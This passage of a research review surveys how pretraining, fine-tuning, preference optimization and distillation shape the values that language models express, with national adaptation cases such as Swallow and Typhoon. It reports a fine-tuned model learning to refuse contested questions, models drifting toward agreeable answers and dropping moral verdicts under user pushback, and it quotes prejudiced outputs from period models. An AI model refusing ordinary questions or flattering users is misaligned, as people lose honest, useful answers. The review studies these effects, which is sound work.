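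Arabic provides a more direct test of whether local-language text is enough. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2024) found a Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic, which English text cannot have caused directly. One possible reason is that much Arabic text is about the rest of the world, since newspapers cover Hollywood and European football, and websites carry translations. If so, a ministry that selects training text by language alone could end up with a model that writes fluent Arabic but still suggests going for a beer after evening prayers.

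## What pretraining leaves in a model

Researchers have tested whether a model picks up the values in its pretraining corpus and whether those values last through post-training, two questions that the bias in Arabic-only models does not settle. Most of these tests used values that have little to do with nations.

### Models trained only on old text

A corpus from another era is a good test of what pretraining leaves in a model, because its values differ so much from those of the modern web. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. This is the model whose answers in The Economist's test rated God as extremely important.

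*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) presented talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with twelve unfinished sentences adapted from old survey questions, on subjects such as contraception, married women's paid work and the death penalty. Each model gave a one-word judgment and then a reason. Their judgments were opposite on ten of the twelve. Talkie called spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

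The researchers chose contested subjects, so the two models would probably disagree less often on moral questions in general. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training, and the team had to force it to take a side. But Yakura and colleagues write that the talkie model had no instruction tuning. Its judgments must therefore have come from its pretraining text, which was nearly all old. (Some later text slipped through the filters, and talkie knows a little about the United Nations.)

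Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. This makes a cleaner comparison possible, but they report how the two models compare on language, arithmetic and general knowledge, not on moral questions.

Talkie's answers may differ from what most people believed in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared its positions with the earliest available Gallup polls on eight of the subjects. They matched on five, when guessing would match on about four. Some of those polls date from decades after 1930, so opinion may have changed by then. But *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, also warns that written records are a biased sample of how people behaved. A country's newspapers, books and websites today likewise overrepresent people who write for a living, and a model trained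 on them may pick up the opinions of journalists and officials more than those of the public.

Local text also contains local prejudice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one invented population statistics about foreign Jews. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. Two prompts are not much evidence, and the first one raised the topic itself, but a government that collects its national literature for pretraining would still have to decide what to leave out.

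People who build such models worry that post-training will undo the effect of the old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning data brings back modern language and perspectives even when it contains no modern facts. For their own model, they accepted a training answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from a source passage written before 1914. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but later used Claude to judge its answers. They acknowledge that this made talkie's behavior less faithful to its period, and an earlier version answered in listicles after the process. Fine-tuning a national model on machine-translated English instructions could likewise undo the effect of pretraining it on local text.

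### "Freedom" and "Love"

The best evidence that values in modern models survive later training comes from reward models. A reward model gives a score to any answer, and developers use the scores to decide which answers to reinforce when they train an assistant. They usually make one by training an existing language model on the same kind of judged pairs that preference optimization uses. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to request *x*, the standard method assumes that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

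P = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *b*) − *r*(*x*, *a*)))

and adjusts the weights to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. Ideally, the scores would then reflect only what the judges prefer.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the scores also depend on which language model the developer started from. They take a question that calls for a one-word answer, score every token in the model's vocabulary as a reply, and see which tokens score highest. In earlier work, members of the team had tested two reward models, trained by the same developer on the same preferences, with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Variations of "Freedom" scored highest in the model built on Meta's Llama, and variations of "Love" scored highest in the one built on Google's Gemma.

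The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. It used words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (freedom, success, ability) and "communion" (love, family, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did when the question asked for the best thing. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst, which suggests that the scores reflect a preference and not just how common the words are.

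Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more words about relationships (communion) than about achievement (agency) among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. They had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

To find where the difference began, the team looked at the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assign to these words as answers, before any reward training. The same split appeared in the finished assistants and in the base models underneath them. The team also ranked every token the two families share by how strongly it distinguishes the Llama assistant from the Gemma one. For a token with probability *p* under Gemma and *q* under Llama, the score is

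½ (*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*).

The difference in logarithms is positive when Llama gives the token a higher probability. The first factor keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the list. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

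Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the final gap, and the team concludes that countering it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the other families. Another team had trained Llama-based and Gemma-based models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a clear gap remained between those too, though that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

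Meta and Google are both American companies, so nationality cannot explain why their models differ. The study shows that a reward model inherits values from its base model, whatever the source of those values. Qwen and Gemma both lean further toward communion than Llama, so Qwen's lean is not good evidence of Chinese collectivism. One Chinese family of models is also too few to show a national pattern.

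One-word answers to abstract questions also differ greatly from advice about a marriage. The preference data was general-purpose, so a developer who chose pairs specifically to change this balance might need far fewer than 100,000. Still, the choice of base model can matter twice for a developer in Seoul who adapts a foreign model, because the assistant and the reward model that scores its answers are each built from a base model. Christian and colleagues call that choice "as much a consideration of values as of performance".

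### Values added before post-training

Developers can also deliberately put particular values into a model before post-training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) worked with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone continued pretraining, which they call mid-training, on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals. They trained some copies further on general requests for help and others on coding tasks, then asked them questions such as how a farmer should manage wild horses. A judge model scored how much consideration each answer gave to the animals.

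| Training after the compassion texts | Score on 30 English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on general requests | 35.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on coding | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general requests | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |

Fine-tuning on code left the values roughly unchanged, while fine-tuning on general requests removed much of their effect. Reinforcement learning lowered the score in both cases, even though it used only 1,500 training examples, compared with 5,000 for fine-tuning. Seawell and colleagues suggest that learning to give general advice interferes with moral judgment because it uses the same parts of the model, whereas learning to code mostly does not. The fine-tuned models differed in the same direction on questions in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

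Some of the loss may reflect general damage to the model. After fine-tuning on general requests, its score on control questions also fell from 56% to 22%, and two of the 20 answers the team inspected were partly garbled. The study covers only one small model and one judge. It gives no score for Llama before the compassion texts, so it cannot show how much those texts added.

General-purpose instruction datasets rarely mention national values, just as they rarely mention compassion for animals. If the result holds more widely, a country could add its values to a model through continued pretraining and then lose many of them by fine-tuning on data made elsewhere. Testing for this loss after each training stage would be wise, as Seawell and colleagues recommend for animal welfare.

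Some evidence also supports the PARAM-1 team's view that developers should not wait until late in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added demonstrations of the desired assistant to the pretraining data. The versions trained on them from the first token did best at following a constitution (a specification for the assistant) and on moral dilemmas about AI risk. This is probably the best argument in this research for training from scratch, because a developer who starts with another company's trained model cannot change its early training. However, the experiment dealt with the character of an AI assistant, not the values of a population. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), on which Seawell and colleagues build, reports that training on documents is more effective for robust values than training on instructions, and a developer can train a foreign base model on documents.

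### How much cultural content each stage contains

Pretraining may matter to culture partly because pretraining data contains most of the cultural text. Sahu and colleagues had a language model label 5.6 million samples from public datasets. It marked 65% of the web documents used for pretraining as cultural, compared with 12% of an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning, 18% of a preference optimization dataset and 0.76% of a reasoning dataset. They call this narrowing the "culture funnel".

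Later training concentrates on technical subjects, which explains part of the decline. Mathematics made up about 42% of the fine-tuning sample, and only 3% of it was cultural. But the cultural share also fell within individual subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88% in pretraining to 49% in fine-tuning and 26% in reasoning data.

The figures are rough for several reasons. The team sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so English made up only about 12% of the pretraining sample. The 65% therefore does not describe a mostly English corpus like PARAM-1's. The labeling model also processed whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later stages. It would miss, for example, an answer that assumes an American wedding when the prompt asks for a wedding speech without naming a country. The cultural label was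 also broad enough to include a request to translate a fantasy title into Brazilian Portuguese.

People did not agree much about what was cultural either, and the labeling model's agreement with the majority view ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. A fall from 65% to under 1% is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

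Developers also choose the funnel, since post-training doesn't require it. For contrast, Sahu and colleagues included an instruction dataset written by volunteers in many languages, and 68% of it was cultural.

A high share of cultural text does not by itself show that a model learns from it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence on knowledge in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B write about food and clothing in 110 cultures and compared the results with its pretraining data. The model produced more items that it had memorized as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and it produced none for some rare cultures. It also tended to mention items that were extremely common in the data, whether or not they suited the culture.

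Sahu and colleagues then tested whether their labels could improve a small multilingual model during fine-tuning. They attached the labels to the prompts and answers, but randomly left many out so that the model would also learn to supply them itself. The resulting model was 8 points more accurate on the etiquette scenes in NormAd than one trained on the same data without labels, and 6 points more accurate on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. It was 1 point less accurate on the everyday facts in BLEnD. The culture labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also labeled each sample's subject, task, location and language.

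Labels cannot supply facts that are missing from the data, so it makes sense that they helped the model more with applying customs than with recalling facts. In another experiment, the team further trained a finished assistant on only the 15% of the fine-tuning data labelled as cultural. This raised its NormAd score by 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Other teams have had better results with data that people wrote or selected for its cultural content.

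### Why more local text may not be enough

Arabic shows that a model can do worse on local things for reasons other than a shortage of text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, collected 58,086 names of Arab and Western foods, places, people and other things, and put them in matching Arabic and English sentences. When asked to pick out the names in the Arabic sentences, Llama 3.3 70B found 96% of Western place names and 81% of Arab ones. In English, it found nearly all of both. When models filled in a blank in an Arab context, they also preferred Western names less often in English than in Arabic, except for food and drink.

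Models handle Arab culture better in English than in Arabic, which a shortage of text about that culture would not obviously explain. Naous and Xu trace much of the difference to the Arabic language itself. Many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", so a model can miss the dish in an Arabic sentence, while "lasagna" has only one meaning in either language. Accuracy even fell for names that appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus, because many of those appearances were of the ordinary word. Names can also be confused with words from other languages that use the Arabic script. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

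Tokenizers can make this worse. Models did worst on place names that their tokenizer treated as a single token, especially when the token was also an ordinary word. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, an Arabic-only model with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best. A larger local vocabulary may therefore make some local names harder to recognize, which complicates the technical case for a domestic tokenizer. The models compared also differ in other ways, and the evidence concerns recognizing names, not moral judgments. Still, it suggests that part of the apparent Western bias in Arabic-only models comes from difficulty with Arabic words.

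Text in a country's language may also be about another country. In the pretraining data that Sahu and colleagues labeled, 19% of the Arabic cultural samples with an identifiable location concerned Egypt and 11% concerned Saudi Arabia, while Qatar was not among the top five countries. For Portuguese, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. For English, India ranked second, after the United States, with 8%. A developer in Portugal or Qatar would therefore have to select text by place as well as language, while one in India could find a good deal of material about India in English.

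### Local text without a domestic trainer

None of these experiments tested whether the trainer's nationality matters, but talkie suggests that the text matters more. Its developers work in the 2020s and wanted to reproduce the past, not promote its morals, yet the text they chose led the model to disapprove of interracial marriage. By the same reasoning, an Indian institution that pretrains mostly on FineWeb should expect a model shaped mostly by that dataset.

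A country therefore has good reason to get its own text into a model before post-training, and to compare the values of several base models before adapting one. It can do both without pretraining a model itself. Seawell and colleagues started from an American model, as did the team that trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media. Undoing what a base model contains may be harder. But even if that takes 100,000 preference pairs, one public dataset that Christian and colleagues used has about 850,000, and collecting new pairs would be a small project compared with pretraining on trillions of tokens.

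Training from scratch has a clearer advantage when the aim is to keep certain knowledge or ideas out of a model. Developers of period models train from scratch because, as Yakura and colleagues note, telling a modern model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not work reliably. A government that wanted a model with no trace of certain foreign ideas would have the same reason, though no national program described so far has gone that far. The resulting model would also be less capable if the remaining text were scarce. Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 54 billion tokens of old text, answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a modern Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered 77%.

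## How post-training changes expressed values

A model's stance on immigration can shift sharply within the first tenth of fine-tuning, even when nobody chose the training data for its political content. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Value Drifts* by saving copies of several models at intervals during post-training and asking each copy the same questions.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained each model on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, in separate runs. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that another OpenAI model generated. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

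The test had 550 questions on 11 contested topics, adapted from prompts that people from 75 countries had written. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The models gave free-form answers, which avoids some of the problems with multiple-choice surveys. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

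Fine-tuning the smallest Llama on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The other models also changed early in training, and they changed more on WildChat than on Alpaca.

These changes match the content of the datasets. About 72% of the WildChat conversations on the test topics were neutral, and in a sample of the neutral ones, 62% were refusals. The Llama model had apparently learned GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues link this to a general tendency of machine-written data to be agreeable, so the model's increased support for immigration may partly reflect an agreeable tone.

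The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values. The study compared fine-tuning only with the later stages of post-training, because the team deliberately left out pretraining.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished products. Both versions of each model behaved similarly on tests of refusals, harmful answers and choices in dilemmas. The team warns that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. It attributes these behaviors to pretraining and fine-tuning together because it did not vary the pretraining.

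### Why preference data often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, and the models' stances mostly stayed where fine-tuning had left them. The method matters less here than what the pairs of answers have in common. DPO, for example, uses the same formula as a reward model, but the score of answer *y* to request *x* comes from the model itself:

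*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) / *p*_ref(*y* | *x*) ).

Here *p*_θ is the probability that the model gives the answer now, *p*_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If both answers support immigration and the preferred one is better organized, the model can learn to organize its answers without changing its view. Most pairs in the two datasets differed much more in length, tone or style than in stance. Some stances still changed, and one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

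To test preference optimization with clearer data, the team had a Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. The preferred answer was the supporting one in some runs and the opposing one in others. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). The table shows how much the probability of the favored stance changed in the smallest Llama after fine-tuning on WildChat.

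| Method | Immigration, favoring support | Immigration, favoring opposition | Abortion, favoring support | Abortion, favoring opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |

DPO on the same data could make a mostly neutral model express firm support for abortion or firm opposition to it, depending only on which answers the team marked as better. But DPO training that favored support for racism left the model's answers on that topic almost unchanged.

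Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods' objectives. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier version, and SimPO stops increasing the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two, which might explain part of DPO's larger effect. Either way, a developer who wants preference optimization to change a model's values needs pairs of answers that differ in those values, and general-purpose datasets contain few of them.

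### Training on a known mixture of opinions

WildChat and Alpaca contain whatever opinions were in their sources. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions exactly. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

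For each pair, they reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each to make training data and kept the other half for testing. They built 11 versions of the data, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer, *p*, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then took three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They trained each one in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order.

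The team measured which group a model sided with by counting the questions on which its answer matched the first group's majority (*n*₁) or the second's (*n*₂). The agreement score is

Agr(*p*) = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

so 0.5 means that the model sides with both equally often. The amplification score measures how much more one-sided the model is than its training data:

Amp(*p*) = Agr(*p*) − *p* when *p* is above 0.5, and *p* − Agr(*p*) when *p* is below 0.5.

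Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 84, the Republican answer to 14 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score is 84/(84 + 14), or about 0.86, and its amplification score is 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16.

Amplification of about this size was common. On questions that the training data covered with different wording, the average amplification score was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. The average for Llama trained with SFT alone was 0.14 on the party questions. Training paths that ended in reinforcement learning produced the least amplification.

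Some of this amplification comes from taking only the model's most probable answer. A model that had learned a 70% mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on each question, so its most probable answer would always be the Democratic one. Liu and colleagues also scored the full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. That check is limited because many of the questions divide the real groups only slightly. On those questions, a model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 can be more one-sided than real Democrats, and the measure then counts it as fully Democratic.

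The effect could still matter to users, who usually see one answer rather than a set of probabilities. If 70% of a country's fine-tuning examples called drinking alcohol wrong, the resulting assistant might give that answer almost every time. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers matched the training mixture much more closely.

Preferences were weaker on questions that the training data did not cover. Averaged over all mixtures and paths, Llama's agreement score on the party questions was 0.36 away from an even split on covered questions and 0.19 away on the others. For education, the distances were 0.37 and 0.09, so training the model to answer like college graduates on some subjects had a fairly small effect on whether it answered like them on others.

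The experiment also covered only American groups, used small models, and had them answer by choosing a numbered option. A national culture may be harder to teach than a party's positions, which tend to go together. A model that picks the expected option may still give quite different advice in conversation.

### What further training undoes

Liu and colleagues then tested how easily a developer could remove a model's existing preference. They made 11 copies of Llama whose answers to the party questions ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and gave each copy a second round of SFT. Every copy moved to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic.

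DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. An extreme copy returned to an even split only when the data contained a clear majority of opinions from the other party. When DPO and then reinforcement learning followed the first round of SFT, four of the 11 copies did not reach an even split with any final mixture.

Some of SFT's advantage may come from its learning rate, which was 40 times DPO's. Developers normally use a lower learning rate for DPO, so the comparison is realistic, but it does not show that DPO is inherently unable to reset a preference.

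The earlier preference also left traces after later training had reversed it. The team trained the copies on another 40 examples with the opposing party's answers. Among copies with three earlier stages of training, about a quarter of the answers switched sides if the first and last stages had favored the same party, compared with 62% to 83% if the last stage had reversed the first. Two models with the same score on a values test can therefore differ in how easily a little more training changes them.

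### Values passed on through unrelated tasks

To test whether distillation passes on values, Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama "teachers" with opposite preferences. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets: school mathematics problems, exam questions, and puzzles about which of two things a sentence refers to. None of the sets contained the opinion questions.

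Smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo "students" then trained on these answers. On average, students of teachers that favored the first group sided with it more often than students of the opposing teachers did, for all three test sets and all three student families. For mathematics, the students learned from written solutions instead of option labels, so a shared habit of picking certain labels cannot fully explain the transfer.

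This could make unwanted values hard to remove by inspecting the data. Google DeepMind has a related problem with Gemini. It studied undesirable traits, including negative emotion and confusion about dates, and found that filtering out fine-tuning examples that show a trait often does surprisingly little to remove it.

Because opinions can transfer through unrelated tasks, distillation is also a more plausible explanation for the tilt that American and Chinese models share. A Chinese company's model could have picked up some of that tilt by training on GPT's solutions to math problems, without copying any opinions. A national developer that pretrains at home and then fine-tunes on a foreign model's answers runs the same risk. But Liu and colleagues deliberately trained their teacher models on one-sided opinions, so an ordinary assistant might pass on less.

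### What the base model still decides

Fine-tuning can change a model's stance quickly, yet Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of their base model's leanings through a great deal of training. These findings are hard to reconcile partly because researchers can rarely measure a base model's values in the same way as an assistant's. Before fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' three models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, whatever the question was, so the team did not score them. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures a base model's values through plain text completion, but warns that this format gives misleading results for chat models. When researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, they can easily mistake learning to answer questions for a change in values.

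Training data can also be examined for evidence of inheritance. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the data behind three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the training data at 0.88. This correlation was already present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. However, eight issues is a small sample, and because the data from both stages leans the same way, the result cannot show which stage contributes more to the models' stances.

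Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets. Models that share a base should resemble each other on traits that come from pretraining, while models that share a dataset should resemble each other on traits that come from fine-tuning. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", the models grouped mainly by base. However, these biases are habits of reasoning, which ordinary instruction data is not designed to change.

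*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which examines which moral verdicts a model abandons when a user pushes back, suggests the opposite. Models with the same base but different post-training changed their verdicts on different questions, and a finished model's pattern of changes was much closer to that of its own DPO stage than to that of its base.

Other comparisons of base and finished models suggest that post-training reshapes what pretraining provided. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), base models already represent several kinds of moral concern separately, and post-training strengthens or weakens these distinctions without creating them. However, distinguishing a remark about purity from one about care is closer to knowledge than to values. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines whether models favor a person's own preference or a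 cultural norm. Post-training moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen toward the person's preference, and moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward the norm. Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese but moved in opposite directions, so these changes do not follow nationality.

The most direct test of pretraining holds post-training fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the pretraining text about AI, and found that this text affected how well aligned the final models were. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is more informative about timing because it varied when models saw short first-person reflections based on a written constitution. It trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted the reflections into about a tenth of the documents. Some models saw them from the start, some only in the last phase of pretraining, and some not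 at all.

After identical fine-tuning, the models with early reflections gave the most weight to truthfulness and justice in moral dilemmas, while the others gave the most weight to learning and creativity. Adding the same reflections late did not change these priorities. On dilemmas about AI risk, models with early reflections scored about 19 percentage points higher than those with late ones, compared with about 4 points higher in a smaller experiment. The benefit of starting early may therefore grow with the amount of pretraining.

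But the advantage on AI risk appeared only when the fine-tuning answers expressed the same character as the reflections, not when the same prompts had ordinary answers. The main experiments also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the early values would survive reinforcement learning.

The paper concludes that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". This is consistent with DPO turning models either for or against abortion, because any model trained on the web has been exposed to both sides of that debate, and post-training only had to make one of them the model's usual answer. A foreign base model's training data probably also includes plenty of Indian opinion on marriage or alcohol. It may include very little from a small community whose customs are mostly unwritten, in which case fine-tuning would have less to bring out.

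The two bodies of evidence also differ in whether training covered the topics tested. Bhatia and colleagues built their preference pairs around the topics they later tested, and Liu and colleagues saw the largest changes on questions their data had covered. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used dilemmas that no stage of training had targeted. Post-training thus seems to have the most influence on the subjects it covers, while the base model's tendencies are more likely to show on other subjects. A developer who trains a foreign model on [local data](#) should test it on subjects that the data left out.

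## Adapting foreign models with local data

Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the national research institute AIST have adapted several foreign models to Japanese under the name Swallow. They use continued pretraining, which can make a model worse at things it already does well. Learning to predict Japanese text changes the same weights that the model uses for English or mathematics, and the training objective does not reward keeping those skills. To limit this forgetting, developers usually mix other kinds of text into the local corpus.

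### Continued pretraining on Japanese text

Early Swallow models started from Llama 2. Their developers expanded the model's vocabulary and then trained it on mostly Japanese text, according to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024). A developer who adapts a foreign model can therefore improve its tokenizer without training a new model from scratch.

In February 2026, the Swallow team released adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes a training corpus of 200 billion tokens, nearly half of it from Japanese web pages. The rest included English, mathematics, code and worked examples of reasoning, which the team added to preserve Qwen's existing abilities. The team then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

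On JamC-QA, a test of knowledge about Japan, the three Swallow models beat Alibaba's own finished versions by 4.6 points (8 billion parameters), 3.6 points (30 billion) and 3.9 points (32 billion). The 32-billion result is a direct before-and-after comparison, because the Swallow team started from Alibaba's finished model. For the 8-billion model, both teams started from the same base and did their own post-training, so the difference could have come from either continued pretraining or post-training. But when the Swallow team tested this model after each stage, its score hardly changed in the stages that followed continued pretraining. The knowledge therefore came mainly from the new text used in continued pretraining, which agrees with Saito and colleagues' findings across 35 models.

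The team's version of Llama 3.1 had improved far more on other Japanese quizzes. Qwen3's original training may already have covered more about Japan, leaving less to add.

There was also some forgetting. The two smaller models had lower English averages than Alibaba's versions, although the largest did better than Qwen3 on many English tasks. The team did not report any tests of values.

### A small post-training recipe for Thai

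In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) tried to find out how little post-training a national model needs. Both are researchers at SCB 10X, the company behind Typhoon, the Thai model that failed to beat Llama 3 on Thai exam questions. They started from ThaiLLM-8B, a version of Qwen3's base model that another project had trained further on 64 billion tokens of Thai text.

They first fine-tuned it on 340,000 examples, of which only 40,000 were Thai. They then used on-policy distillation, in which the model learns partly from answers it has written itself. At each step, a stronger Qwen model supplies its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the smaller model's probabilities toward them. This corrects the mistakes the smaller model actually makes. Post-training took about two days on eight GPUs.

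| Test | Qwen3-8B | Typhoon-S-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in Thai (out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Thai exams and regional knowledge | 64% | 67% |
| Thai questions, with Wikipedia search | 23% | 37% |
| Mathematics in English | 81% | 72% |
| Advanced science in English | 41% | 31% |
| Programming | 63% | 33% |

At least part of the loss in mathematics shown in the lower half of the table probably comes from replacing Alibaba's post-training with a much smaller effort, rather than from forgetting caused by the Thai text. When the researchers applied a similar recipe to a smaller Qwen base model without the extra Thai pretraining, it scored 74% in mathematics, compared with 87% for Alibaba's finished version.

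Without the Thai fine-tuning examples, the same small model scored 4.4 instead of 5.7 for conversation in Thai after supervised fine-tuning, and 34% instead of 65% on a test of writing in the usual Thai mixture of Thai and English. Its score on Thai exams and regional knowledge stayed at about 61% or 62%. The examples taught the model to respond properly in Thai but didn't teach it more about Thailand, which is not surprising because a larger Qwen model had written the answers.

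Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on Thai law. Reinforcement learning raised its share of correct answers from 5.9% to 15.8%. This training only scored the model's answers and never showed it the law, so the model had probably known more Thai law than its first answers suggested.

To add new knowledge as well, they combined reinforcement learning with ordinary next-token training on legal passages:

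L = L_RL + λ*b* L_text.

Here λ is 0.1, and *b* is 1 on a random 60% of training steps and 0 on the rest. This raised the score to 19.3%, with little change in general ability. Using questions and answers instead of raw passages gave 16.9%. The test had only about 300 questions, so the gain from the legal text was roughly ten correct answers, which could be luck. GPT-5 scored 28.8%. A version of the small model that learned to search a collection of legal documents scored 78%, against 75% for GPT-5 with comparable tools.

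### Training a few added weights

Most teams that adapt a model to a culture do not retrain all of it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and *r* = 8, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can keep one such addition per country and remove it to get the original model back.

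Xu, Leng and colleagues used LoRA in CultureSPA, a method that needs almost no outside data about a culture. They had Llama 3 8B generate roughly 13,000 questions modeled on the World Values Survey. The model answered each question first with no country named, and then as a person from each of 18 countries. If naming the country changed the answer, the team kept the question and the new answer as a training example. They used the resulting 62,127 examples to train one model for all 18 countries on a single GPU.

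The team scored the result against the most common human answer to each of 260 real survey questions. With *a*ᵢ for that answer, *r*ᵢ for the model's answer and *d* for the largest possible distance between the two sets, the score is

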